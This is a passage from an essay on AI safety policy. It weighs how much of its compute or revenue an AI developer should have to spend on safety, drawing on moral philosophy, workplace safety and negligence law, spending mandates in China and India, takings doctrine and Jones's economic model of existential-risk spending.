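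Pummer's conditional permission supports the opposite conclusion, because competing with modest safeguards cuts the total risk by 0.3 percentage points. In his examples, unlike this case, a partial rescue harms nobody. Still, if everyone's risk falls from 5 to 4.7 percent, it is hard to see who could complain that the developer should have stayed out. People could complain that it didn't cut the risk to 4.3 percent, which is a good reason for a law requiring the extra spending. The law should also bind the developer's rivals, so that the developer can no longer argue that a careful company's departure leaves only companies that are free to be careless.

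### Three kinds of safety spending

The proposals for a share of compute cover very different kinds of work. Some of it makes the developer's own systems safe, for example by testing a new model for dangerous abilities and monitoring it in use. Some produces knowledge that every developer can use, such as better methods for detecting whether a model is deceiving its users. Some defends people against other companies' systems, for example by building tools that find software flaws before those companies' AI agents exploit them.

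A developer's duty to protect people is strongest for its own systems, because there it comes from the duty not to endanger others. Its duty to defend people against other companies' systems is mostly a duty of rescue, and the arguments for a limit on sacrifice apply to the developer about as well as they apply to a rich donor. That duty is stronger if the developer contributed to the danger, for instance because thieves copied its poorly protected model or its published methods made a rival's system possible.

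Research that serves everyone falls between these two. A developer that profits from frontier AI helps create a common problem, so it owes more towards a solution than a bakery does. But thousands of others benefit from the results, and no particular developer has to produce them to make its own model safe. If a developer needs a new method before it can release its model safely, paying for that method is part of making its own systems safe, even if it later publishes the results.

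The table divides the $2.0bn that a 25 percent floor would require of the invented developer. The split is invented too.

| Use of the safety compute | $ billion | Main source of the duty | Whether a cap could excuse the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making its own systems safe | 0.8 | Not endangering others | No, because it can hold the system back |
| Research that serves everyone | 0.8 | Sharing in a common problem | Yes |
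| Defence against others' systems | 0.4 | Helping people in danger | Yes, unless it helped to create the danger |

A cap of $1bn on all safety compute would let the company stop halfway, and it might well do so by cutting the testing of its own models. If the same cap covered only the last two uses, it would save the company $0.2bn and would not limit the first $0.8bn. This narrower cap would help the company much less and harm the public much less. But the company would have a reason to reclassify work on its own systems as research for everyone, so auditors would have to check the labels.

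Kagan notes that someone could have a moral duty to make a sacrifice even if it would be unjust for society to force them to make it. A very rich developer could therefore be wrong to stop funding shared research once it reaches a legal cap, even if the cap is fair.

### What a company can lose

The discussion so far has treated the company as a person who makes choices and bears their costs. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that companies do make choices, and that these can't be reduced to the opinions of their members. In an example Pettit has used, three employees who jointly own a firm decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a device that guards against electric shocks. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of them rejects a different condition, so all three would vote against buying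 it. But two of the three accept each condition, so if the firm votes on each condition separately, it will buy a device that none of its members wants to pay for.

A company that needs consistent policies must be able to reach conclusions of this kind, and List and Pettit think this ability makes it fit to be held responsible. If they are right, a developer can have its own duty to make its models safe, in addition to its executives' duties, and it can't escape blame by showing that each employee acted reasonably.

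A company's losses don't necessarily matter in the way a person's do, even if it is an agent. List and Pettit themselves hold that what matters in the end is how things go for individuals, and that groups should have rights only as far as this serves people. On that view, a company can owe a sacrifice without having any welfare of its own to lose. If companies aren't agents at all, only shareholders, staff and customers can bear the loss. The two views differ on whom to blame for an unsafe model, but a cap doesn't protect the company for its own sake on either of them.

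A defender of a sacrifice threshold could say that the company's revenue is a convenient stand-in for the interests of all these people, but how well it represents them depends on who pays.

### Who pays for a mandate

A law can require the company to pay for safety measures, but the company passes the cost on to its customers, investors and staff. How much customers pay depends largely on competition. If all developers must meet the same mandate, each can raise its prices without losing many customers to the others. If the mandate applies to only one developer, that developer can't raise its prices far, so its investors and staff pay more of the cost.

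Suppose the invented developer has 10 million paying customers and 2,000 staff, who cost it an average of $1m each a year. Half of the extra $1.6bn reaches customers as higher prices, so each pays $80 more a year. Another $0.2bn comes out of staff pay, so each employee loses $100,000, a tenth of an unusually high income. Investors bear the remaining $0.6bn by putting in more money or accepting a smaller claim on future profits. The mandate takes 16 percent of the company's revenue, but nobody in this example suffers the kind of loss that makes Singer's or Cullity's demands seem extreme.

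Some people could lose much more than the average. A small business might depend on a model that becomes too expensive, or a developer might close an office. A cap on the company's total spending is a clumsy way to protect them, because the company could stay below the cap and still lay off the same people. Severance pay, notice and phasing in the mandate would help them more directly.

Investors have an especially weak claim to further protection. They chose to buy shares, and limited liability already means they can lose no more than they invested. If a model does more damage than the company can pay for, the victims bear the rest. A sacrifice threshold that also limited what the company must spend to prevent that damage would protect investors a second time, again at the victims' expense.

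A mandate can also harm people who have no connection with the company. If it slows capability research, patients may wait longer for a medicine that AI could have helped to discover. That loss is serious, and it is a reason to compare all the losses the mandate causes, including the company's, with its benefits. But patients' losses don't depend on whether the developer's spending on the mandate has reached a tenth of its revenue. A benefit-linked limit could count them in c, while a cap based on the company's means would not account for them.

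### Corporate generosity and market failures

Business ethicists have asked whether companies can go beyond duty at all. *Supererogation: Beyond Positive Deviance and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Mazutis, 2014) argues that management research had overlooked acts beyond duty, called supererogatory acts, and that its existing categories don't capture them. *A Qualified Account of Supererogation* (Tencati, Misani and Castaldo, 2020) discusses companies that help people in ways that neither law nor morality requires and that seem to go against the companies' own business interests.

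In 1987 the drug company Merck promised to give away its medicine for river blindness for as long as anyone needed it. Merck hadn't caused the disease, and the people who had it were too poor to pay. Nobody would have called Merck generous for testing its own medicines for dangerous side effects. A developer that gives compute to independent safety researchers may resemble Merck giving away its medicine, but when it tests its own models, it is doing what any drug company has to do before selling a medicine.

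Managers who make gifts on a company's behalf are also giving away other people's money, unlike individuals who give their own. In 1970 the economist Milton Friedman argued against corporate social responsibility on the grounds that an executive who spends on social causes is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or employees without their consent. Friedman accepted that companies must follow the law, so his objection applies far more to voluntary giving than to a legal mandate. The objection also gives managers who want to spend more on shared research a reason to welcome a mandate.

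*Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), by the philosopher Joseph Heath, separates a company's duties from generosity more sharply. Heath argues that society lets companies pursue profit because competition normally leads them to supply goods that people want at prices close to what they cost. A company that profits by exploiting a market failure uses that permission without providing the benefit that justifies it. One such failure is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. Pollution is the usual example, and the risk that an AI model harms people who never bought it is another.

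On Heath's account, a developer has a right to seek profit only if it pays to make its own models safe. If it had to pay for all the harm it expected to cause, it would take every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented. That is the benefit-linked limit with k set to 1. This reasoning doesn't support capping safety spending at a tenth of revenue. It is harder to apply to a catastrophe that would kill billions of people, because no company could compensate the victims and the loss has no market price.

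Heath's account gives a developer much less reason to pay for research that its rivals will use, since companies don't exploit a market failure merely by leaving a public good to the state. But one of his rules is that companies shouldn't oppose regulation that corrects market failures. A developer that follows this rule could refuse to fund shared safety research on its own, but couldn't lobby against a levy that made every developer pay.

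## How other safety law limits what firms must spend

Courts and regulators have long had to decide how much a mine owner must spend on supporting tunnels, a foundry on cleaning its air, or an employer on adapting a disabled worker's desk. Their decisions don't bind AI developers, so they apply here only by analogy. But they show what limits lawmakers have accepted for other businesses, and few of those limits resemble a sacrifice threshold.

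### Gross disproportion in Britain

The leading British case began when the side of an underground road in a coal mine collapsed and killed a miner. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran the country's mines. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach had not been "reasonably practicable", according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr.

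In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. The owner has a defence only if it proves that the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The Board hadn't proved this, so the widow won.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces British workplace safety law, treats this as a comparison of costs and benefits with a bias towards safety. A firm may refuse a measure only if the cost divided by the benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor". This is the benefit-linked limit, c ≤ k × B, with the disproportion factor as k. No court has said how to choose the factor, and HSE has no formula for it. HSE inspectors have rules of thumb, which date back to evidence for an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station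 in the 1980s. Under these, the factor is up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

Scheffler's prerogative lets people favour their own interests, which makes k less than 1, while British law makes k greater than 1. If k is 10, a firm may have to spend £10 to spare other people £1 of expected harm. The two rules needn't conflict, since HSE mostly deals with firms that create the danger, not with people who could help strangers.

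HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* uses the example of a chemical plant with a 25-year life and a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year. It multiplies the number of casualties an explosion would cause by HSE's 2003 monetary values for them, and by the chance of an explosion over the plant's lifetime.

| Result of an explosion | People | Value for each person | Expected harm over 25 years |
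|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

Because the consequences would be severe, HSE uses a factor of 10, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. If a new cooling system would do so for £60,000, the company would have to install it. With a factor of 3, the limit would be about £28,000 and the company could refuse, but it would have to justify using the smaller factor.

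The £93,000 limit is the same for a family firm and a multinational. HSE doesn't consider a firm's size, whether it can afford a measure or whether its project would remain viable, because it wants firms to compete on equal terms. If ability to pay counted, a struggling company could run a more dangerous plant than its competitors and undercut them. On this approach, an AI developer couldn't refuse a safeguard for its model just because it cost more than a tenth of the developer's revenue.

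HSE is also strict about what counts as a sacrifice. A firm may count the cost of installing and running a measure and any production it permanently loses, but must subtract any savings. If production is only delayed, as when oil stays in the ground while engineers work on a platform, the firm may count little more than the interest on the delayed income. A developer that postponed a release could reasonably argue that models, unlike oil, lose value quickly as rivals catch up, but it would have to show how much it had lost. It couldn't count the losses of patients waiting for a medicine that the model might help discover, because HSE counts only costs to the firm.

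Most firms never do this calculation. They follow established good practice, and they can't use a cost-benefit analysis to justify departing from it unless their alternative is clearly at least as effective. Even what every firm in an industry does may fall short of good practice. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the "reasonably practicable" standard lets the regulator set goals instead of prescribing measures, but applying it takes judgement. Frontier AI has much less settled practice than chemical manufacturing, so developers and regulators would need to rely more on calculation, with less reliable numbers. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that if a safety measure's cost exceeds the limit by less than this, the firm hasn't made a compelling case for refusing it. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by much more than a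 factor of three.

Some risks are too high to allow, however much it would cost to reduce them. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests that a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, is generally intolerable. A firm that can't afford to get below the relevant limit normally has to stop the activity. The AI Futures Project's illustrative ceiling, a 1 percent risk of AI takeover per company each month, amounts to about 11 percent a year. If a takeover killed everyone, that yearly risk would be more than a thousand times HSE's limit for the public.

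HSE makes one concession to firms whose whole business is dangerous. It can't reject a design that the business needs to achieve its essential purpose. It can only insist that the firm reduce the design's risks as far as is reasonably practicable. A frontier developer might claim that building the most capable models is its essential purpose. But HSE expects such cases to be rare, and the concession wouldn't make an intolerable risk acceptable.

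### Feasibility in American workplaces

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 has a separate rule for toxic materials and harmful physical agents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must set the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers serious damage to health, even after a working life of exposure. Three court decisions in 1980 and 1981 largely determined how much OSHA may require of employers under this rule.

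The first concerned benzene, a chemical that can cause leukaemia. OSHA had cut the permitted level from 10 parts per million of air to 1, without finding that 10 parts per million had ever given anyone leukaemia. It assumed that no level of a cancer-causing chemical is safe and chose the lowest level industry could achieve. In the Benzene case (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit. Under the main opinion, which four of the nine justices supported on this point, a safe workplace need not be free of risk, so OSHA must find a significant risk before it sets a standard. The opinion suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death could reasonably count as significant, while one in a billion probably wouldn't.

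Under a similar rule for AI, a regulator would need evidence of significant risk before it could require even a cheap safeguard. It couldn't estimate that risk from the rate of past AI catastrophes, because there haven't been any. But the justices didn't require an exact probability or anything close to scientific certainty, and they allowed OSHA some leeway where scientific knowledge is limited. A regulator might be able to rely on tests showing that a model can help make a weapon, without waiting for someone to use one.

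Once OSHA has found a significant risk, it doesn't have to show that a standard's benefits justify its costs. The Supreme Court settled this in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), known as the Cotton Dust case. Cotton dust damages the lungs and had severely disabled at least 35,000 current and retired mill workers, or 1 in 12. OSHA estimated that its standard for the dust would cost the cotton industry $656.5m, and the industry argued that the agency had to show a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits. The majority held that "feasible" in the statute means "capable of being done". In its view, Congress had already put workers' health above every consideration except those that would make protecting it unachievable.

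Courts also had to decide how much cost makes a standard infeasible. In *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), a case about lead, the federal appeals court in Washington set a very high limit, which it applied again in *North America's Building Trades Unions v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (2017). A standard is economically feasible if it doesn't threaten massive dislocation in an industry or put the industry's existence at risk. It may be financially burdensome and even "portend disaster for some marginal firms". OSHA can also require protection that no firm has yet achieved, provided it allows reasonable time and has substantial evidence that companies making a vigorous effort could develop the technology.

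This feasibility test is closer to a sacrifice threshold than gross disproportion is, because the limit depends on what an industry can bear and doesn't rise with the benefit. But it protects industries, not individual firms, so a developer with weak finances couldn't rely on it if its rivals could afford to comply. OSHA must also show that a standard is unlikely to threaten the industry's competitive structure, so the loss of one company might matter more in an industry with only a few leading companies than the loss of one foundry among hundreds.

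The 2017 case concerned silica, a dust from rock, sand and concrete that causes an incurable lung disease. OSHA estimated that its new limit would prevent 642 deaths a year. To check whether each industry could afford the limit, the agency compared the yearly cost with the industry's revenue and profits. OSHA generally considers a standard feasible if it costs an industry less than 1 percent of revenue or 10 percent of profit. If the cost is higher, OSHA analyzes the industry further and may still conclude that it can afford the standard.

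Costs were well below the screens in construction and foundries, reaching at most 3.66 percent of profit in any part of construction and 5.62 percent in any part of the foundry industry. They were closer to the screens in hydraulic fracturing, which uses sand to extract oil and gas, at 0.56 percent of revenue and 7.94 percent of profit. Costs exceeded the screens for small fracturing firms and very small foundries. OSHA looked further, found no threat of massive dislocation and kept the rule, and the court upheld its finding. Fracturing firms had five years to comply.

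OSHA has a separate test for small businesses, according to American Action Forum's *Regulation Review*. It considers the silica rule's effect on them significant if the rule costs them 1 percent of their revenue or 5 percent of their profit. An agency that can't rule out a significant effect on many small firms must publish an analysis of that effect, but it doesn't have to exempt the firms.

OSHA uses its 1 percent figure to decide when to look more closely, and firms must still meet the standard if compliance turns out to cost more. The figure is therefore not a precedent for capping a developer's safety spending. The profit screen would also be of little use for a developer that makes a loss, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026.

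The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, has asked for a less demanding test. In its *Post-Hearing Comments on OSHA's Proposed Heat Injury and Illness Prevention* (2025), the office finds it hard to believe that Congress meant to allow any regulation short of destroying an industry, and it wants OSHA to tie feasibility to cost-benefit analysis. It sees an opportunity in *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear statutes. That decision may help less than the office hopes with toxic substances, because the Court itself decided what "feasible" means in Cotton Dust, though Congress could still change the statute.

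### Negligence and reasonable care

A developer can also face claims from people its models injure, even if no safety statute applies. In a negligence case, the court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk with its cargo. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand reasoned that the owner was negligent if the burden of adequate precautions was less than the probability that the barge would break away multiplied by the gravity of the resulting injury. He concluded that in a busy wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone on board during working hours.

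Under Hand's formula, a developer is negligent if it omits a precaution for which c < B. This is a benefit-linked limit with k = 1, so it is less strict than gross disproportion. Suppose a filter would cost the invented developer $5m a year and reduce the yearly chance of a $1bn fraud by 2 percentage points. The filter averts $20m of expected harm a year, so omitting it is negligent, however large the developer's total safety budget. If a second filter costs another $5m a year but reduces the chance by only a further 0.2 points, it averts $2m, and the developer may omit it.

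Judges and juries seldom have figures this precise. In an AI case, they would probably hear evidence about what a careful developer would have done, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, fixing known flaws before release and watching for misuse afterwards. Other developers' practices would be relevant but not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, which would have picked up the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Hand thought an entire trade could be too slow to adopt a useful device. Even if every developer gave 6 percent of its research compute to safety, a court could find that reasonable care required more.

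Courts generally hold rich and poor defendants to the same standard of care, so having less money than Google doesn't entitle a start-up to release a more dangerous model. Courts make an exception for dangers that the defendant didn't create. In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1966), lightning set fire to a tree in Western Australia. The landowner had the tree cut down but left it to burn itself out, and the fire spread to his neighbours' land. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, found him liable because he could easily have put the fire out with water. But it added that when a hazard arises on someone's land through no fault of their own, courts should expect less of an owner with few resources than of one with many.

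A developer couldn't use this exception to excuse its own dangerous model, because that isn't an outside hazard like lightning. But it might invoke the exception if the law required it to protect the public from other companies' systems.

### Hardship that depends on size

American employment law has the clearest examples of duties limited by what a particular firm can afford. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled workers, such as a ramp or special software, unless doing so would cause "undue hardship". The Act defines this as significant difficulty or expense. The factors for judging it include the cost of the accommodation, the finances and size of both the workplace and the whole company, and the kind of business the company runs. A $20,000 ramp might therefore be an undue hardship for a shop with twenty employees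 but not for a national chain.

The House of Representatives voted down an amendment that would have treated an accommodation as an undue hardship if it cost more than 10 percent of the worker's salary. The limit would have been easy to calculate, but a worker earning $20,000 could have claimed only $2,000 worth of help from even the richest employer, while an executive earning $300,000 could have claimed $30,000. A sacrifice threshold for AI developers would raise the same problem of choosing a base that has some connection with the duty.

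Courts have also considered whether an accommodation is worth its cost. In *Vande Zande v. Wisconsin Department of Administration* (1995), an employee who used a wheelchair wanted her employer to lower the sink in an office kitchen. This might have cost only $150, which the state could afford, but she could already use a sink in the bathroom. Judge Richard Posner ruled against her, explaining that an employer can refuse an accommodation if the cost is excessive in relation to either the benefit or the employer's financial health.

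The Civil Rights Act similarly requires employers to accommodate religious practice unless this causes undue hardship. Many courts had let employers refuse anything that cost more than a trifle. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), a case brought by a Christian postal worker who refused to deliver parcels on Sundays. An employer must now show that the accommodation would result in substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business. The Court told judges to consider the employer's size and operating costs but set no percentage, and it sent the case back to the lower courts.

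The law requires employers to share the cost of accommodating workers' disabilities and religions, even though employers didn't cause or choose them, and it seems fair that larger employers should bear more of that cost. That makes undue hardship a better model for shared safety research, which benefits everyone, than for testing a developer's own models. An undue hardship standard would also be less predictable than a fixed percentage, because a developer might learn only in court whether its hardship was undue.

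### Laws that fix a share

China requires companies in mining, construction, chemicals and other hazardous industries to set money aside for safety and spend it on listed purposes, such as protective equipment, inspections and training. Coal mines set aside a fixed sum for each tonne they produce. Under the rules that the finance and emergency management ministries revised in 2022, companies that make or store hazardous chemicals set aside a share of the previous year's revenue.

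| Part of the previous year's revenue | Share set aside for safety |
|---|---|
| First 10m yuan | 4.5 percent |
| From 10m to 100m yuan | 2.25 percent |
| From 100m to 1bn yuan | 0.55 percent |
| Above 1bn yuan | 0.2 percent |

The rates work like income tax bands, except that they fall as revenue rises. A chemical company with revenue of 2bn yuan must set aside about 9.4m yuan, or just under 0.5 percent. One with the invented developer's revenue of $10bn, or roughly 70bn yuan, would have to set aside about $21m, or just over 0.2 percent. A quarter of the developer's compute would cost nearly a hundred times that.

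The Chinese percentages don't limit what a firm must spend. If the money it has set aside runs out, it must pay for further safety measures as ordinary business costs. If it spends less than it sets aside, the balance grows, and the firm can stop contributing once the balance reaches three times the previous year's required contribution. This pause keeps idle money from piling up, but it also shows a weakness of fixed shares, since a firm may have nothing useful to spend the money on.

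It is hard to tell how much the funds have improved safety. Chinese coal mines began paying into them in 2004. According to official figures, coal mining deaths fell from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to a few hundred a year by 2020, even though output more than doubled. The funds may have helped to pay for safer equipment, but in the same period the government also closed thousands of small, dangerous mines, tightened inspections and encouraged mechanisation.

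Researchers have better evidence on a spending rule in India, though it covers social causes rather than safety. Under the Companies Act 2013, companies above certain levels of net worth, turnover or profit must spend at least 2 percent of their average net profit over the previous three years on causes such as education, health and the environment. At first, a company that spent less only had to explain why. Since 2021, companies have had to transfer any unspent money to designated accounts or public funds, and can be fined if they don't.

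Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna studied the early effects in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (2018). Firms that had been spending less than 2 percent increased their spending, but large firms that had been spending more reduced theirs, possibly because such spending no longer distinguished a company once the law required it of everyone. Similarly, if the law required AI developers to devote 5 percent of their compute to safety, a developer that had been devoting 8 percent to show that it was responsible might cut back to 5 percent.

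Hariom Manchiraju and Shivaram Rajgopal, in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?* (2017), compared companies the rule covered with companies it didn't, and estimated that it lowered the share prices of affected firms by about 4 percent. A permanent charge of 2 percent of profit would explain a fall of perhaps 2 or 3 percent, depending on tax, so investors may also have expected administrative costs or further demands. The two studies suggest that requiring a fixed share can change how much companies spend, but neither measured how much good the money did.

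### Constitutional limits

A constitution might limit what safety rules may cost even if the legislature does not. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. A regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far, even if it leaves the owner in possession. Courts usually decide this with the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), weighing the regulation's economic impact on the owner, its interference with the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action.

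New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower of more than fifty storeys above the station. The tower would have brought in millions of dollars a year, but the Supreme Court found no taking, partly because the owner could go on using the station as before and earn a reasonable return. A developer under a 25 percent floor would likewise keep its chips, its models and most of its business. If it had spent billions on chips before anyone proposed the rule, its strongest argument would be that the rule upset its expectations. But the Court remarked in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that owners of property other than land should know that new regulation might make it worthless.

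A law that made developers hand over their chips would be more vulnerable to a takings challenge than one that regulated how they used them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a federal program to support raisin prices was a taking because it required growers to give the government 47 percent of their crop in one year and 30 percent in another. The government could have limited raisin sales without compensating growers. A requirement that developers give a quarter of their computing capacity to a government laboratory might fail for the same reason as the raisin program. The AI Futures Project's floor avoids most of this difficulty because companies could keep the compute for their own safety research.

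Retroactive costs are also open to legal challenge. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), five justices found it unconstitutional to make a company pay for retired miners' health care about thirty years after it had left the coal business. Four relied on the takings clause and one on due process. A minimum for future compute use is much easier to defend than a requirement to pay for research that a developer should have done in the past. However, *An Empirical Study of Implicit Takings* (2016), by James Krier and Stewart Sterk, examined more than 2,000 court decisions and concluded that takings claims against regulation almost never succeed.

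In the European Union, companies have rights to property and to conduct a business, but the law may restrict both for good reasons. Any restriction must be proportionate, which means suited to its aim, no more burdensome than necessary, and not excessive in relation to the aim. A developer's best argument against a resource mandate would be that it isn't necessary, because an outcome standard could make models equally safe at lower cost.

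The EU's Court of Justice gives legislators wide discretion on such questions. In *Fedesa* (1990), it upheld a ban on giving certain hormones to livestock, although the companies that sold them disputed the evidence of harm. The court said it would overturn such a measure only if it was manifestly inappropriate, and that an important enough aim could justify even substantial financial losses for some businesses. A safety mandate with a plausible scientific basis would probably survive, unless the spending it required could do little for safety.

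Companies occasionally win challenges to safety rules. After several food scares, an EU directive required makers of animal feed to list the ingredients by weight, within a margin of 15 percent, and to tell customers the exact composition on request. In *ABNA* (2005), the Court of Justice accepted the list but struck down the duty to reveal exact recipes. The duty threatened the makers' trade secrets and did little for public health, since the approximate list was already available and inspectors could obtain the exact figures. An AI developer might argue similarly against a rule requiring it to publish the details of its research, if a regulator could check its safety work confidentially.

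## Calculating the amount from the size of the risk

Courts and safety inspectors usually weigh the cost of one precaution at a time, such as a cooling system for a chemical plant or a watchman for a barge, against the harm it would prevent. Two economists have made this comparison for AI safety as a whole. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates what share of its national income the United States should spend to keep AI from killing everyone. Gan calculates how a regulator should divide a single developer's compute. Both give specific percentages, but these depend heavily on guesses about how dangerous AI is and how well safety spending works.

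### The value of a statistical life

To compare money with a risk of death, economists use the value of a statistical life, which they calculate from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10m to prevent one expected death. The $10m isn't an amount that anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. American agencies use a figure of about $10m when they write safety rules.

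If a life is valued at $10m, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than the average American produces in a year, which is about $85,000. But the $100,000 protects the rest of someone's life, perhaps 40 years, and a country could spread the payment over the years before the danger arrives. Jones puts the annual payment at 5 to 10 percent of income if the danger is 10 to 20 years away. He also compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. He concedes that this doesn't show that 4 percent was the right amount.

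How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. Jones, who teaches at Stanford, imagines a typical person who divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. The chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. The person gets satisfaction u(c) from consumption now and, if there is no extinction, the rest of life, which is worth V. Because it lies in the future, it counts for slightly less, and β is the discount. The person chooses x to maximise

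u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y.

Another dollar for safety costs the satisfaction of a dollar's consumption, written u′(c). In return, it reduces the chance of losing βV by a small amount, −δ′(x). Spending should rise until the loss and the gain are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

Dividing by u′(c) converts the value of the rest of life into dollars:

1 = −δ′(x) × βV / u′(c)

The last term, βV / u′(c), is the value of a statistical life. If it is $10m, people should keep paying for safety until another dollar from each of them lowers everyone's chance of death by only 1 in 10 million, a reduction worth exactly $1 to each person.

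The following example uses invented figures for how much risk each payment removes.

| Spending per person | Risk removed, percentage points | Worth to each person at $10m a life |
|---|---|---|
| First $500 | 0.02 | $2,000 |
| Second $500 | 0.01 | $1,000 |
| Third $500 | 0.005 | $500 |
| Fourth $500 | 0.0025 | $250 |

Under Jones's rule, the country should stop after the third payment, having spent $1,500 per person, or about $510bn in total, because the fourth costs twice what it is worth. But all four together cost $2,000 per person and are worth $3,750, so a regulator who looked only at the totals would approve the fourth as well. A benefit-linked limit, c ≤ k × B, with k set to 1 therefore gives the same answer as Jones's rule only if the regulator applies it to each addition to the programme.

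### What share of GDP Jones recommends

In his baseline case, Jones assumes a 1 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction, with the danger coming once, in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, cutting the total risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Each additional year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk that remains. Jones gives no weight to future generations.

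On these assumptions, he finds that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. The table shows how his answer changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best share of GDP each year, percent |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
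| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A statistical life is worth $5m | 8.3 |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

A larger risk or a higher value of life always raises the best share. The best share is lower than in the baseline both when safety spending works badly, because much of it isn't worth buying, and when it works very well, because a smaller amount is enough.

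Jones's model justifies no spending at all when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. Making spending a fifth as effective as in the baseline is enough to produce this result. To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent. The best share was zero in a third of the simulations and at least 1 percent in 65 percent. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

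These shares look too high for the assumptions behind them. Jones estimates that removing the whole 1 percent risk is worth 5 to 10 percent of income a year, but in his baseline the country pays 15.8 percent a year to remove a third of it. Over ten years this costs about $134,000 per person, while cutting the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million.

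The likely cause is a mismatch of units. Jones's equations treat ten years' income as one unit of spending but measure the value of life in single years of consumption, so lives count for ten times too much relative to money. With both measured in years, the baseline assumptions justify no spending. If the other assumptions stay the same, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At an initial risk of 5 percent, the best amount to spend is about 8 percent of GDP. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. His conclusion that the country should spend a great deal could still be right, but only if the risk is larger than the 1 percent he starts from or the spending is more effective than he assumes.

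Little is known about how effective the spending would be. On Jones's baseline assumptions, the first $10bn would lower the chance of extinction by only about 1.2 in a million, which is worth about $4bn. But safety research is a small field, and its first $10bn might achieve much more by going to the most obvious problems. If it lowered the risk by three times the baseline estimate, it would be worth the cost.

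Spending could also do harm. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) discusses Jones's paper. One commenter there worries that spending $100bn a year might leave the world worse off than spending nothing, and observes that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of increasing it. In Jones's equations, more spending never raises the risk. Another commenter, writing with AI help, points out that some charities in poor countries save lives at a cost of about $5,000 each, 1/2,000 of the $10m per life that Jones uses. AI safety could still be a good investment for Americans who want to protect themselves, but the difference matters to anyone deciding where a donation would do the most good.

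### Why a share of GDP isn't a share of revenue

Jones's percentages are shares of a country's GDP and can't be applied directly to a company's revenue. One percent of American GDP is more than $310bn a year (Gilson 2026). The invented developer, with revenue of $10bn, couldn't pay a tenth of that. But 1 percent of its revenue is $0.1bn, a fifth of what it already spends on safety, so a rule requiring that percentage would let it cut its safety spending by 80 percent.

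A share of GDP makes sense in Jones's model because the people who earn the income are also the people in danger, so the share measures how much of their income they would pay for their own safety. A developer's revenue has no such connection to the number of people the developer endangers. A company with $100m in revenue and plenty of investor money could train a model as dangerous as one from a company with a hundred times the revenue.

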